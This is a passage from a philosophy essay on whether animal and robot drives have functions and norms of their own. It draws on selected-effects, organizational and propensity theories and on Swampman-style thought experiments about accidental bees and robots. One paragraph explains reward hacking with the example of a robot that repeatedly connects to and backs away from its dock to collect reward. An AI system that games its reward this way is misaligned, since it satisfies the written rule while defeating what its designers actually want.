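This shows that the designers no longer determine everything about the result, and they might not even know what the arrows mean. But they still decided that blocking would count as success. A robot that finds its own way to the dock may own its route in Räz's sense, although the engineer set the standard for a good route.

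In a related objection, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä compare robots to people manipulated into having certain goals, and conclude that robots can't be responsible for what they do. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, answer with the example of a taxi driver who runs over a man lying in the road because stopping would cost him money. They argue that the driver is ruthless even if a bad upbringing or evil neuroscientists made him so. They say the same of a self-driving taxi that runs someone over to maximize profit, and argue that we can fittingly disapprove of it.

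Part of their case rests on the reward theory of desire. On this theory, wanting something for its own sake means having a learning system in which representing that thing makes a positive learning signal more likely. The robot would therefore want to be at its dock, no matter who arranged for docking to produce the signal.

Altehenger and colleagues show that a motive can be a system's own even if someone else put it there. This differs from ownership in source, since nobody doubts that the desire would be in the robot and not in the engineer. It also doesn't always depend on learning, because they consider theories on which design alone can give a machine desires.

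Rewards often fail to match what their designers want, which is a better reason to doubt that the norm is merely borrowed. Suppose the engineer rewards the robot every time it connects to the dock, without ending the episode. The robot may learn to connect, back away and connect again all day, which engineers call reward hacking. On Shea's view, the habit's function is to produce connections, because that effect made the habit stable. The habit performs this function very well, although the engineer wanted a charged robot and clean floors.

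The learned standard therefore depends on the rule the engineer wrote, but it can conflict with her purpose in writing it. When the robot bounces on and off the dock, it isn't serving her purpose or anyone else's. This is the closest ordinary training comes to giving a robot a norm that originates in the robot itself. It falls short because the engineer wrote the rule only to get something she wanted from the robot. The bouncing also has no obvious benefit for the robot.

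### Inborn rewards and evolved controllers

A bee can learn that clover is worth visiting because sugar already rewards her. Natural selection made sugar rewarding to her, without any choice on her part. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes such inborn evaluators as stand-ins for natural selection, or what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors". For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison in it can kill the animal. These evaluators can be wrong, since some poisonous fruits are sweet, but selection eliminates animals that make such mistakes systematically.

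The bee and the robot therefore both have an evaluator that existed before learning began and habits that the evaluator helped to shape. If learning makes a need a system's own, it should do so in both. Their evaluators have different sources, since the bee's came from evolution, a process without purposes, and the robot's came from an engineer.

People can also shape learned needs. An experimenter can train a bee to visit blue cards by putting sugar water on them. This habit depends on the experimenter's purposes, but the bee's attraction to sugar doesn't, and the sugar water feeds her as nectar would.

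Engineers can evolve a controller, the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements, instead of specifying a reward for each robot to learn from. They might start with a hundred random controllers, try each one in a robot and score the results. They then copy the best ones with small random changes and repeat this for many generations. Suppose the score measures only how much floor a robot cleans. Controllers that happen to send robots to the charging dock before the battery runs out will get more cleaning done, so the engineers will copy them more often, and eventually the robots will reliably go and charge.

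On Millikan's definition, charging is a direct proper function of the controller, even if nobody thought of charging. The controller is a copy of earlier controllers that kept robots charged, and it exists partly because they did. As written, Neander's definition doesn't cover the controller, because it is about organisms, genes and inclusive fitness.

The engineers still chose the score, much as breeders chose long wool in Merino sheep, so the robot's need to charge depends on their wish for clean floors. Heylighen similarly argues that users' demands select technology in general for its usefulness to them, and that nothing selects it for surviving and reproducing independently.

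People usually select technology according to their own wishes, but selection can also happen without them. Engineers might, for example, abandon their robots in a warehouse with power points and a supply of empty robot bodies, where a charged robot can copy its controller into an empty body, with occasional errors, but a flat one can't. Controllers that find power would then spread without anyone scoring them. The engineers made this process possible, but their preferences would no longer decide what it favours. After enough generations, the standard for the robots' charging drive would be their own in source, just as the standard for a bee's hunger is. Evolving a controller is therefore not enough to make a need the robot's own in source, because somebody's wishes may still determine which controllers get copied.

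### Preferences that a system acquires or chooses

Heylighen argues that current AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". Language models learn from human text and then from people's reactions to their answers. They can become very good at imitating human judgements, but in his view they don't make these judgements out of a drive to keep themselves going. His two main reasons are that AI systems are selected for usefulness and that they don't produce their own parts or maintain the flow of energy they need. If the power failed, he says, the AI would stop and do nothing to restore it.

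The words "acquired" and "inherent" don't capture this difference very well. A bee acquires her preference for a patch of clover, while the rule that gave DQN its rewards was in place before it played its first game. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as a more efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution. The power failure example also works only for some machines. Staff maintain the power supply for a language model in a data centre, but the robot goes to its dock when its own power runs low. Heylighen could reply that the robot doesn't build or repair itself, but then his contrast would be about upkeep, and it would apply equally to a robot that learned to charge and to one with a fixed program.

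Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent could choose its own reward function. In the simplest version, it picks a goal state and gets a reward of 1 only while it is in that state. To choose the goal, it uses a "subjective function", a higher-level standard that depends on the agent's own condition. Gershman's main example is expected prediction error, which comes down to

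$$U=V-\hat V$$

where $V$ is how much future reward the agent would really get by pursuing the goal and $\hat V$ is its present estimate. The agent is drawn to goals that will turn out better than it expects. Once it has learned exactly what a goal is worth, $U$ falls to zero and it moves on to something else.

Gershman connects this with an experiment on children aged four and five. Some pencils on a wall were within easy reach, and others were so high that the children had to jump for them. Children told to get a pencil mostly took an easy one, but those told to play tended to jump for a high one, even though nobody had set them that goal.

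This freedom could be dangerous for a robot. If reaching the dock is worth 8 and the robot knows it, then $U=0$. If exploring a cupboard is worth 6 but the robot's estimate is only 2, then $U=4$, and it will explore the cupboard even if its battery is nearly flat. Gershman also describes a version that gives some weight to $V$ itself, though somebody has to set that weight. With a weight of 0.8 on $V$ and 0.2 on $U$, the dock scores 6.4 and the cupboard 5.6, so the robot goes to charge.

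Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. Even if it were, an engineer would choose the subjective function instead of the reward. Gershman also notes that any such system is mathematically equivalent to one with a single fixed level of reward, if its state description includes enough about the agent. So the engineer still decides how the system chooses its goals. She has less control over particular goals, since she may not foresee that the robot will take an interest in the cupboard. The children didn't choose to enjoy a challenge either, but no engineer decided that they should.

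## Swamp creatures: drives without a history

Selection, design and training all give a drive its standard through something in the past. To find out how much depends on that past, philosophers imagine a system that has none. In the best-known case, from 1987, Donald Davidson imagined himself standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to recognize Davidson's friends, greets them in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles.

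Davidson thought Swampman couldn't really recognize anyone, because he had never met anyone. Swampman also never learned the word "house" by dealing with houses, so the sound means nothing when he makes it, and Davidson didn't see how he could have any thoughts. This was a point about Swampman's personal past. Davidson allowed that accidental creatures could think once they had had time to build up the right connections with the world.

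Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, recalls that in 1984 she had imagined her own example of an accidental double. She denied it beliefs, hopes and fears because it had no evolutionary history. Her position combined teleosemantics, the view that what a mental state is about depends on its function, with the view that functions come from selection. Critics used Swampman against this combination. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, grants that it seems odd to deny that Swampman can notice the wetness of the water he is standing in. If he can, representing the world doesn't require a history of selection.

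### A bee and a robot assembled by chance

The case is simpler for drives because it doesn't involve language or beliefs. Suppose lightning turns a heap of leaves into an exact copy of a hungry forager honeybee. The copy's blood sugar is low, the octopamine in her brain is high, and she sets off for the nearest clover. She drinks any nectar she finds until the shortfall is gone, and she dies if she finds none.

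On the selected-effects theory, nothing in her is supposed to do any of this, because her hunger wasn't copied from any earlier hunger and her genes match a real bee's only by coincidence. So her hunger can't malfunction either. Two bees might starve beside the same flowers because neither has any appetite. One comes from a hive and has the mutation in *CYP9Q1*, and the other is a chance-made copy of her. The theory implies that only the first bee's hunger loop is faulty.

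Under the theory, the swamp bee still needs sugar in the sense that she will die without it, because she has the same chemistry as any other bee. But the drive that gets her to the sugar has no function.

People tend to accept this sort of verdict more readily for machines. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes Dretske's example of a whirlwind that assembles a car identical, molecule for molecule, to his own Toyota. The apparent fuel gauge would move as the tank emptied, but it doesn't have the function of indicating the fuel level, so for Dretske it doesn't represent it. If the gauge stuck at "full", it wouldn't be malfunctioning. Dretske expects us to agree about the car and invites us to extend the verdict to Swampman.

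A whirlwind could also assemble a copy of the charging robot, which then drives to a dock formed in the same storm. Nobody chose its target of 60%. It has no maker whose intention it could carry out, no earlier models that people copied, and no producer with a function to pass on. Without a history, the robot therefore has no designed functions, just as the swamp bee has no evolved ones. Anyone who uses the swamp bee to argue that hunger doesn't need a history should consider whether the same is true of the charging drive.

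A medical example supports the same conclusion. Papineau's *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001) discusses patients whom David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson imagine receiving silicon implants in place of damaged brain parts. A designed implant could get a function from the technician who made it, which would supply the missing history. For that reason alone, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson switch to an implant that forms by fluke in the laboratory overnight and ends up in the patient by mistake. It would be absurd for the patient to complain about its origin if it worked perfectly.

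If people react differently to the bee and the robot, a lack of history can't explain the difference, since neither has a history. Perhaps they care that the bee dies, or are used to asking what a machine's maker wanted. Someone who is sure that the function of the swamp bee's hunger is to make it find food could reverse Dretske's strategy and conclude that the accidental car has a fuel gauge.

The swamp robot is also a problem for the borrowing argument. It has no designer from whom to borrow its need for charge, so if its drive has a standard at all, that standard is its own in source. But it would be strange if the robot owned its need just because it lacks a maker, when its wiring is identical to a designed robot's. Whether a standard is the robot's own in source seems to matter only when something else has already supplied the standard.

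### Accepting the verdict

Millikan accepts that Swampman's organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to an observer's interests. She writes that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking. Swampman also isn't tall or short, or quick or slow, because those words compare him with his biological group and he has none. Butlin accepts a similar conclusion about agency.

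This goes a little too far when applied to the swamp bee. She may not be small for a forager, since she isn't a forager, but she can still be low on sugar. "Low" can mean too low for her to keep flying, rather than lower than in other honeybees, and we can find that out by watching her.

Millikan's verdict looks more plausible when the accidental creature is badly made. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an imaginary Swampwoman who looks like Millikan but copes poorly with the world because her brain only loosely resembles Millikan's. We would be inclined to say that her "concepts" aren't definitely about anything, rather than that she has many false beliefs about her family and her cats. If someone scrambled Millikan's own brain into the same state, we would be much more willing to say that Millikan had false beliefs.

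Something similar could happen to a drive. Suppose an insect formed by chance, much like a bee, flies to gravel whenever her sugar falls. We would call this damaged hunger in a bee from a hive, but in the accidental insect it might be a bad drive for finding nectar or a good drive for finding gravel, in an animal that can't live on gravel. She will starve in either case, and we can't tell from her starving whether the fault is in her drive or in her gut, which can't digest stone. With a hive bee, we can rule out a fault in the gut because we know the history of bees.

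Accepting the verdict has more troubling consequences when it is applied to beliefs. Papineau used to accept it, until a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would then be all right to kill swamp people and eat them. Papineau first thought of answering that swamp people could still be conscious. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows and pigs are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing people is supposed to be worse because they make plans and form relationships, which swamp people could not do if they had no beliefs or desires.

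Denying that the swamp bee's hunger has a function has no such consequence. If it is wrong to starve a bee, it is wrong because of what starving does to her, not because of how her ancestors foraged. A selected-effects theorist can therefore accept with little difficulty that the swamp bee's hunger has no function, as long as nobody uses functions to decide what is good or bad for her.

### Whether imaginary cases count

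Many defenders of selected functions would prefer not to argue about swamp creatures. Neander added the example of a Swampcow, a double of a cow formed by chance. Biologists assign animals to species by descent, so by their definition a Swampcow isn't a cow, and Neander thinks philosophers shouldn't change that definition.

Millikan agrees about species but asks why anyone should care about biologists' usage. She answers that science depends on groups she calls real kinds, whose members resemble each other for a reason, so that we can learn about most of them by studying a few. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of earlier frogs' genes and selection weeds out most harmful changes. Davidson and Swampman belong to one real kind because they have the same inner structure. Davidson and the reader belong to another, the human species, but it doesn't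 follow that Swampman and the reader share a kind. Similarly, a beekeeper who expects the swamp bee to like sugar water will be right, but only because the story makes the swamp bee a copy of a bee that liked it.

Papineau's 2001 reply relies on a comparison with water. In an imaginary world where the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers is XYZ instead of H<sub>2</sub>O, a traveller dying of thirst would gladly drink it. This shows that the traveller cares about what the liquid does, but it isn't evidence against the chemists' claim that water in the actual world is H<sub>2</sub>O. Papineau says that teleosemantics, similarly, identifies which states play the role of beliefs and desires in actual creatures, and that an imaginary swamp creature is irrelevant to that.

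This reply protects the theory but does little to explain what gives a drive its standard. Every actual hungry bee has ancestors, needs sugar and has a body organized to get it, so we can't learn from ordinary bees which of these facts matters. The reply also suits Millikan, who offers a theoretical definition like that of water, better than Neander, who offers an analysis of a concept, because an imaginary case can be evidence about a concept even if nothing like it ever happens.

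The reply also depends on there being no actual swamp creatures. Papineau admits that actual ones would be a threat, although a few might be set aside as exceptions, as chemists set aside a few odd molecules of heavy water. Biologists have told Millikan that Swampman is impossible, because large molecules such as haemoglobin don't form just because the right parts are thrown together. She considers making him by reversing the decay of a corpse, but then his body would also work in reverse, with his digestive system turning nutrients into food.

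Sebastián (2016), in *Functions and mental representation*, replaces lightning with genetic engineering. A random number generator produces a string of zeros and ones, and a computer translates each pair into one of the four letters of DNA. A machine then builds the DNA, and a scientist puts it into a cell that can grow into a complete organism. Nearly every attempt would fail, since there are about $10^{602}$ possible sequences for a stretch of DNA only 1,000 letters long. But the laws of nature allow the process to produce a humanlike baby, Randoman, who could grow up, go to school and get a PhD.

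The process could also produce something just like a honeybee. Its DNA would not be a copy of any bee's, but the egg cell would be a product of evolution, so it might pass on a function to the hunger it helped to build. Sebastián denies that Randoman's mental states get a function this way, because selection didn't favour such cells for producing states that indicate things. That is less persuasive for hunger, since selection surely did favour egg cells that grew into animals able to feed themselves. A better reason to deny the hunger a function is that derived functions require a roughly normal origin, which an egg full of random DNA doesn't have.

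Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that creatures relevantly like Swampman have already existed. At some point a random mutation gave an animal a new type of internal state, which responded to something in the animal's surroundings and made it act in a way that helped it survive. According to teleosemantics, the state represented nothing in that animal but did represent something in the offspring that inherited it, even though parent and offspring behaved alike. Gradual evolution doesn't remove the problem, because there must still have been a first case. This happened more than once, since every new type of representation had to appear first in some animal.

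Peters notes that the argument extends to any theory that bases functions on history. On such a theory, the first animal that moved towards sugar when its own reserves were low had a new drive with no function, although the same drive in its young had one. Defenders of selected functions therefore can't dismiss the problem as fiction. But this conclusion is far easier to accept than the one about Swampman, because the animal's other organs had functions and its new drive was a lucky accident, like a loose nut that happens to adjust a valve.

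Peters also mentions Graham Macdonald's worry that if the first such state represented nothing, selection can't have favoured it for representing. This problem doesn't arise for functions. Hunger had to get animals to sugar before selection could favour it for doing so, but that didn't have to be its function yet.

### Whether history belongs to the nature of a drive

Peter Schulte objects to comparing the role of selection in belief to the role of H<sub>2</sub>O in water. Being H<sub>2</sub>O is what makes something water, because it explains how water behaves. Water also covers 71% of the Earth, but that isn't what makes it water. A history of selection doesn't explain how a belief behaves now. Swampman's states behave exactly as Davidson's did without that history, so something the two have in common should explain the behavior.

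In a 2022 paper, Papineau replies that Schulte is asking for the wrong explanation. The nature of a kind has to explain why certain features keep occurring together across its members, not how each member comes to have them. For example, swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, large mouths or beaks and the ability to swoop. They share this combination because selection shaped each of them to catch insects in the air, not because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Papineau thinks this shared selection pressure makes them a kind. He thinks the same is true of systems that represent the world, because sophisticated eyes, for instance, evolved separately dozens of times. In 2001 he left open whether Swampman would have beliefs, but he now says that Swampman definitely would not represent anything.

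Animal hungers may form a kind in this way too. In many species, food becomes more attractive as energy reserves fall, hunger competes with other needs, and the animal learns where to look for food. A history of selection would help explain why these features go together. But the same reasoning applies to charging drives. A gauge, a threshold and a way of finding the dock occur together because engineers faced similar problems and copied each other's solutions. So if history is part of the nature of evolved drives, the same is true of designed ones.

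One can also accept Papineau's account of kinds and still think that a drive can have a standard of success without belonging to the usual kind. A dragonfly formed by accident would not be an aerial insectivore in his sense, but it would go hungry if it kept missing flies. So the argument needs a further step, from what unites drives as a kind to what makes a particular drive succeed or fail.

Schulte suggests, on behalf of teleosemantics, that our everyday idea of a belief may already include a standard that true beliefs meet, and that selection explains this standard. Papineau is sympathetic but rejects the suggestion. He argues that selection can't explain why we really ought to judge truly, since it may also have shaped our knuckles for hitting people, and that wouldn't mean we ought to hit them. A weak standard, like the rule against socks with sandals, doesn't need selection to explain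 it. Selection does explain a third sense, in which a thing is "supposed" to do what it was designed for, but Papineau's opponents deny that this sense is part of the everyday idea of a belief.

Schulte's suggestion works better for functions than for beliefs, because a theory of function tries to explain exactly "what it is supposed to do". An opponent would have to show that something other than selection or design can explain this.

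### Theories that do without history

One such attempt, Timothy Schroeder's, fits drives closely. He holds that regulation gives things their functions, as Hundertmark explains in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023). A regulating system can register that it has reached its goal state, feeds information about its present state and its output back into itself, and uses that information to get closer to the goal. Whatever the system regulates has the function of doing what the system steers it towards. From her first moment, then, the swamp bee's flight would have the function of getting her to food, and the swamp robot's wheels would likewise have the function of getting it to the dock.

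On Nanay's theory, a trait's function is whatever would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness if the trait did it. This is meant to work without any history, but surprisingly, the copied bee's hunger may still have no function on this theory. A worker bee usually contributes to her fitness by helping relatives, and the copy has none, since she only looks like a sister of the bees in the nearest hive. Sugar would keep her alive without doing much for her fitness. The underlying problem, which Hundertmark mentions in a footnote, is that inclusive fitness depends on kinship, which depends on descent.

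Hundertmark's main objection is a dilemma about dispositions, meaning what a thing would do in certain conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, though it won't dissolve in water. We can call it soluble only if we set aside the cling film and consider the cube in standard conditions. Schroeder's theory likewise depends on what a regulating system would do, which varies with the body and surroundings it is in.

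Suppose someone puts the hungry swamp bee in an empty jar, where nothing she does can raise her blood sugar. If her actual surroundings count, the loop can no longer regulate her sugar, so it loses its function when the lid goes on and regains it when the lid comes off. That can't be right, because the trapped bee's hunger is a good example of a drive that has a function but can't perform it. If only standard conditions count, we need a way to tell which conditions are standard. Hundertmark argues that we would naturally mean a body and surroundings in which everything works as designed. But design in organisms is explained by selection, and the swamp bee has no history of selection, so she loses her functions again.

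Hundertmark's own examples concern mental representation, such as the visual imagery of people whose eyes no longer send signals to the brain. The dilemma is less severe for drives, because standard conditions could instead be those in which the system can keep itself going. For a bee, these include flowers and exclude jars, which we can discover without knowing her ancestry. Hundertmark leaves room for an answer like this but asks its supporters to work it out, as organizational theories try to do for functions in general. The answer's implications are less clear for the swamp robot, which doesn't rebuild itself and won't fall apart if it stops.

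### Taking away the history

A recent defence of Swampman drops the claim that he is an example of a creature with beliefs, and uses him instead to illustrate how scientific explanations work. We can find out what an explanation relies on by removing one thing and checking whether the explanation still succeeds. Researchers studying how toads recognize worms do something similar when they show a toad strips of moving cardboard. If the toad snaps at the cardboard, it can't be relying on anything that only real worms have. Nobody rejects this experiment because cardboard isn't prey, and likewise it would not matter if Swampman did not belong to the same real kind as other people.

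Suppose we send a hungry honeybee to one laboratory and a copy of her that formed by chance to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Using the same methods and assumptions, both laboratories will find low blood sugar and raised octopamine, and both will correctly predict that their bee will drink. So the explanation of how a bee's hunger works doesn't depend on her history, but the explanation of why she has it does. The second laboratory would wrongly conclude that its bee's hunger had evolved.

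The two bees that have no appetite are a harder case. Both laboratories might trace the problem to dopamine and report a defect, but the second would be comparing its bee with honeybees in general, on the false assumption that she came from a hive. If the scientists learned the truth, they could still say that she would starve and which change to her brain would save her. Theories of function disagree about whether the scientists should still call her brain defective.

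The illustration therefore works better against teleosemantics, its original target, than against a selected-effects theory of function. If explanations that appeal to representations succeed equally well for a creature without a history, we have reason to think history isn't part of what a representation is. But physiologists can explain how a drive works without deciding whether it is supposed to work that way, so their explanations could succeed equally well even if function requires a history.

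### When a swamp bee would acquire functions

On Schroeder's theory, the swamp bee and the swamp robot both have functions as soon as they exist, as long as standard conditions don't depend on history. The robot could also quickly get a function from people. If someone found it and put it to work cleaning floors, its charging drive would have a marginal function on Artiga's theory, because the finder controls the robot and intends to use it that way. That function would depend on the finder's purposes, even though nobody made the robot.

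Learning might give the bee functions within a day. Suppose she tries several patches of flowers, finds nectar in a patch of clover and starts to return there. On Garson's theory, the connections in her brain that outlast others because they get her to the clover now have the function of getting her there. On Roloff's approach, the habit has no function, because a learned habit gets its function from the learning mechanism, and the swamp bee's learning mechanism has none to pass on. Garson's theory also has the odd result that her habit of visiting the clover would have a function, while the hunger that made the clover rewarding would not.

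The hunger itself could acquire a function only through descendants, and a lone worker is unlikely to have any. Sebastián recounts a more useful case, which the philosopher Christopher Boorse proposed in 1976. Boorse imagined a whole population of rabbits coming into existence by accident, and thought we could attribute functions to their organs even though they had no history of selection. Suppose instead that a honeybee colony appears this way, with a queen, workers and drones. The workers collect nectar and the colony raises young. In time the old queen leaves with many of the workers to start a second colony, and a new queen takes over the nest.

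On Buller's weak theory, hunger has a function in the first generation of offspring, since it is hereditary and has already helped their parents to reproduce. The strong theory also requires variation. If every bee in the accidental colony has the same kind of hunger, selection cannot favor it until a mutation produces a worse version and the bees that have it do badly. That could take many generations, during which hunger would send workers to flowers, but doing so would not be its function.

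Griffiths's time limit might further delay the point at which a new lineage's hunger gains a function. He counts only the most recent period long enough for a useless trait to have started to degenerate, and a new lineage would not yet have existed that long. Once it had, its hunger would have the same function as that of ordinary honeybees, because nothing before that period counts for them either.

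## Theories that ground needs in present organization

Several theories base a drive's function on what it contributes to an animal or a machine now. Under these theories, the hunger of an accidental bee colony would have a function immediately, rather than only after many generations. The theories differ on what a drive has to contribute to, and therefore on whether the robot's charging drive should be classed with the bee's hunger.

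### Causal roles and goals

Cummins uses functions to explain how complicated things work, and denies that a trait's function explains why the trait is there. On his theory, a part's function is what it contributes to a capacity of the whole system. For example, we can explain how a bee keeps herself fed by saying that one part registers low sugar, another makes flowers attractive and another steers her towards them. The same kind of explanation works for the robot's ability to keep itself charged. It also works for the swamp bee and the swamp robot, because it doesn't depend on where their parts came from.

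This account gives all four drives a function but no norm. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, point out that nerve cells produce heat as well as signals, and that both effects are causal roles. Someone who studies how bees starve could even analyse what a missing appetite contributes to starvation. Cummins's supporters can say that we pick the capacities that interest us, but Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, object that interest isn't enough, since people are interested in rainbows but mists plainly aren't for making them.

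Dong and Piccinini describe Brandon Conley's attempt to add malfunction to Cummins's approach. On Conley's account, a part malfunctions if it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. The bee with the *CYP9Q1* mutation then has defective hunger because other bees' hunger gets them to food, and a robot with a loose wire is faulty because the same part works in similar robots. But a prototype that never reaches its dock has no similar working robots to compare it with.

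Christopher Boorse instead narrows the theory by counting only contributions to a system's goals. Roughly, a system has a goal if it tends to reach or keep a certain state by correcting for disturbances, and the main goals of organisms are to survive and reproduce. Hunger contributes to the bee's survival, and the charging drive contributes to the robot's goal of staying charged. The chance-made copies of the bee and robot correct for disturbances in the same way, so they have goals too.

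*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno 2009) repeats Mark Bedau's objection that Boorse's definition of a goal can't exclude physical systems that just settle into equilibrium. The definition also counts whatever target a system happens to have as a goal. If a faulty regulator held a bee's sugar at a level that slowly killed her, the parts that kept it there would be contributing to one of her goals. Boorse could answer that survival matters more, but then survival would be setting the standard instead of regulation.

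Boorse explains malfunction by appealing to what is usual for a creature's kind. As Bigelow and Pargetter describe his view, a trait has a function for a creature if it helps enough others of that kind to survive. Applying this view to the swamp bee requires deciding which kind it belongs to. The view also implies that if a pesticide eliminated hunger in most honeybees for long enough, hunger would presumably lose its function, even though the bees were dying for lack of it.

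Dong and Piccinini favour a newer version that gives organisms four goals: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. On this version, a function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to one of these goals. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, saving people from bombs does not become a function of headaches, because headaches don't regularly do this. The version can explain the function of the worker bee's sting, which helps others. But Dong and Piccinini describe the goals as ones that populations must pursue to continue existing, and many animals persist without helping others except as part of their own reproduction.

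### Propensities and nearby optima

Bigelow and Pargetter want to explain hunger's persistence by its function. That explanation is circular if hunger has a function only because it persisted. In their theory, a trait has a function if it "confers a survival-enhancing propensity" on a creature in its natural habitat. A propensity is a tendency that a thing can have without ever showing it, just as a glass can be fragile without breaking. Hunger therefore has a function even in a bee that dies on her first flight, and it had one in the first animal that got hungry.

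They also imagine a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. The selected-effects theory implies that nothing in that world has a function, which they find implausible. On their own theory, the swamp bee's hunger has a function immediately, as long as we can say what her natural habitat is. A meadow seems the obvious answer, though she has been in one for only a moment.

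The theory accounts for some failures better than others. If a bee's gut stops absorbing sugar, her hunger keeps its function, because it would help her survive if the rest of her body were healthy. But the mutant bee's hunger loop is itself broken and wouldn't help her in any body or environment. It seems to have no function, which would mean it can't malfunction.

Bigelow and Pargetter use the bee's sting as an example of a clear function that most bees never perform, but the sting is also a difficulty for them. Stinging a mammal kills a honeybee worker, so it doesn't improve her own chances of survival. They do allow a small organism to have a function within a larger system, such as a pond, so they could say that the sting's function is to help the colony survive.

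Peter McLaughlin objects that the theory gives every trait an endless list of functions, and Mossio and colleagues endorse this objection. For almost any effect of a trait, we can think of some situation in the creature's habitat in which that effect would help. Bigelow and Pargetter discuss a real case, the sound of the heartbeat, which now helps people survive because doctors listen to it. They suggest excluding effects like this, which would be present whether or not they were useful.

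For artifacts, they replace the propensity to survive with a propensity for people to select the thing. The charging drive has a function if its effects make people likely to choose it for their present purposes, whatever the original designer planned. The swamp robot could also have a function if somebody wanted a robot that charged itself. Neither the swamp robot nor the swamp bee has a past, but only the robot's function would depend on people's purposes.

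In *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?*, Cao defines a trait's function as what the trait is under selection pressure to do, even if no selection has happened yet. We can picture a landscape in which each point is a possible version of an animal and the height is its fitness. The present environment fixes the shape of the landscape, and selection tends to push a population up to a nearby peak. A trait on the slopes around a peak has the function that the trait performs at the peak. The mutant bee is slightly downhill from bees whose hunger gets them to food, so her hunger has the function of getting her to food regardless of her ancestry, even though it fails to do so.

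Cao applies the same idea to learning and to the training of artificial networks, where an objective function takes the place of fitness. On this proposal, while a robot was still learning to seek its dock, its habit of leaving the kitchen could already have the function of getting it to the dock, even if the robot was not yet good at getting there. An exact swamp copy would have the same learning program and reward rule, so its habits would be under the same pressure, even though nobody had chosen the reward. A swamp robot with a fixed program would be under no such pressure unless somebody began choosing among robots.

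A lone swamp bee has a similar problem because she has no relatives, so better hunger could do little for her fitness. A whole accidental colony, however, would face selection pressure immediately. The proposal also needs a way to decide which peak counts as nearby. From the mutant bee's position, one route might lead to workers that forage well and another to workers that stay in the nest and get food from their sisters. Her missing appetite would be a serious defect in a forager but perhaps harmless in a bee that others feed.

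### How closure works

Organizational theories start from the fact that some things exist only as long as they keep working. Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, compare a rock with a living cell. The cooling that made the rock ended long ago, and the rock now holds together without doing anything. Splitting it produces two smaller rocks. A cell has to take in energy to rebuild itself, and cutting it at an arbitrary point usually makes it collapse into its chemical constituents.

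Christensen and Bickhard call a system autonomous if it helps to create the conditions it needs to exist. A process is useful to such a system if it helps to create those conditions. McLaughlin had already based functions on the organization of systems that reproduce themselves. Mossio and colleagues consider his central idea the same as their own and aim to make it precise.

They begin with something simpler than a cell. The heat of a candle flame vaporizes wax and draws in oxygen, which keeps the wax burning, which produces more heat. They call this kind of circle *closure*: what the system does helps to maintain the conditions that allow it to keep doing it. A flame has closure but its parts have no functions, because they all contribute to the same single effect. In a cell, by contrast, the membrane keeps the concentrations of chemicals right, while DNA serves as a template for replacing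 proteins that decay. A part of a system has a function if it meets three conditions:

1. The part contributes to maintaining the system's organization.
2. That organization produces and maintains the part.
3. The system produces different parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The bee's hunger meets all three. When her sugar falls, hunger sends her to a flower, and the nectar supplies energy to her muscles, gut and brain. Her cells use some of that energy to replace worn-out proteins, including those in the hunger loop, which keeps the loop working. Without the loop, she would run out of fuel and the body that maintains it would break down. Her wings, gut and hunger each do something different to keep her alive.

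Closure explains both why the hunger loop is still there and what it is supposed to do. The selected-effects theory also explains a trait's presence by its effects, but it refers to what the trait did in earlier animals. Under closure, what a bee's hunger does helps explain why that same hunger persists during the bee's own life.

Nectar helps maintain the bee, and she will die without it, but it has no function in this sense because her body didn't make it. Mossio and colleagues call such things useful, a category that also includes oxygen and gravity. So the bee's need for sugar comes from what her body requires, and the function of her hunger is to get that requirement met.

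For Christensen and Bickhard, the basic kind of failure is an unmet requirement. The mutant bee's cells need sugar and don't get it, which would be equally true if her gut were faulty or the meadow were empty. They can then compare how serious failures are by asking how many other processes depend on the one that failed. They complain that, under the selected-effects theory, mild short-sightedness and total heart failure count as equally dysfunctional. But they leave aside what it takes for a particular part to have a function, and think causal history may have a role there.

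Mossio and colleagues do assign the fault to a part of the mutant bee, her hunger loop. Her body builds and maintains the loop, but the loop contributes nothing in return, so it is dysfunctional relative to the way foraging honeybees stay alive. If a beekeeper feeds her by hand, she stays alive in a different way, much as a blind person finds other ways of getting around. On the selected-effects theory, the loop malfunctions whether or not she is fed by hand.

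### When the swamp bee qualifies

The three conditions imply an answer about the swamp bee's hunger, although Mossio and colleagues don't discuss such a case. Her hunger starts contributing to her survival as soon as it gets her to a flower. The second condition is harder to meet, because lightning produced her hunger loop. But her cells immediately begin maintaining the loop, replacing its proteins as they wear out.

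If hunger only has to help maintain the loop, the swamp bee's hunger has a function almost at once. If her body also has to have produced the hunger, it has no function until her body has produced enough of the loop, which should take far less time than the generations that selection requires. The theory groups self-maintaining systems by how they work rather than by descent, so a swamp bee with no appetite could also count as a defective forager.

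The theory is less definite about the accidental insect that flies to gravel. The insect's cells lack fuel, so something has certainly failed. Whether the fault lies in its drive or its gut depends on which way of staying alive we compare it with, and there may be no fact that settles this.

### A robot that repairs itself

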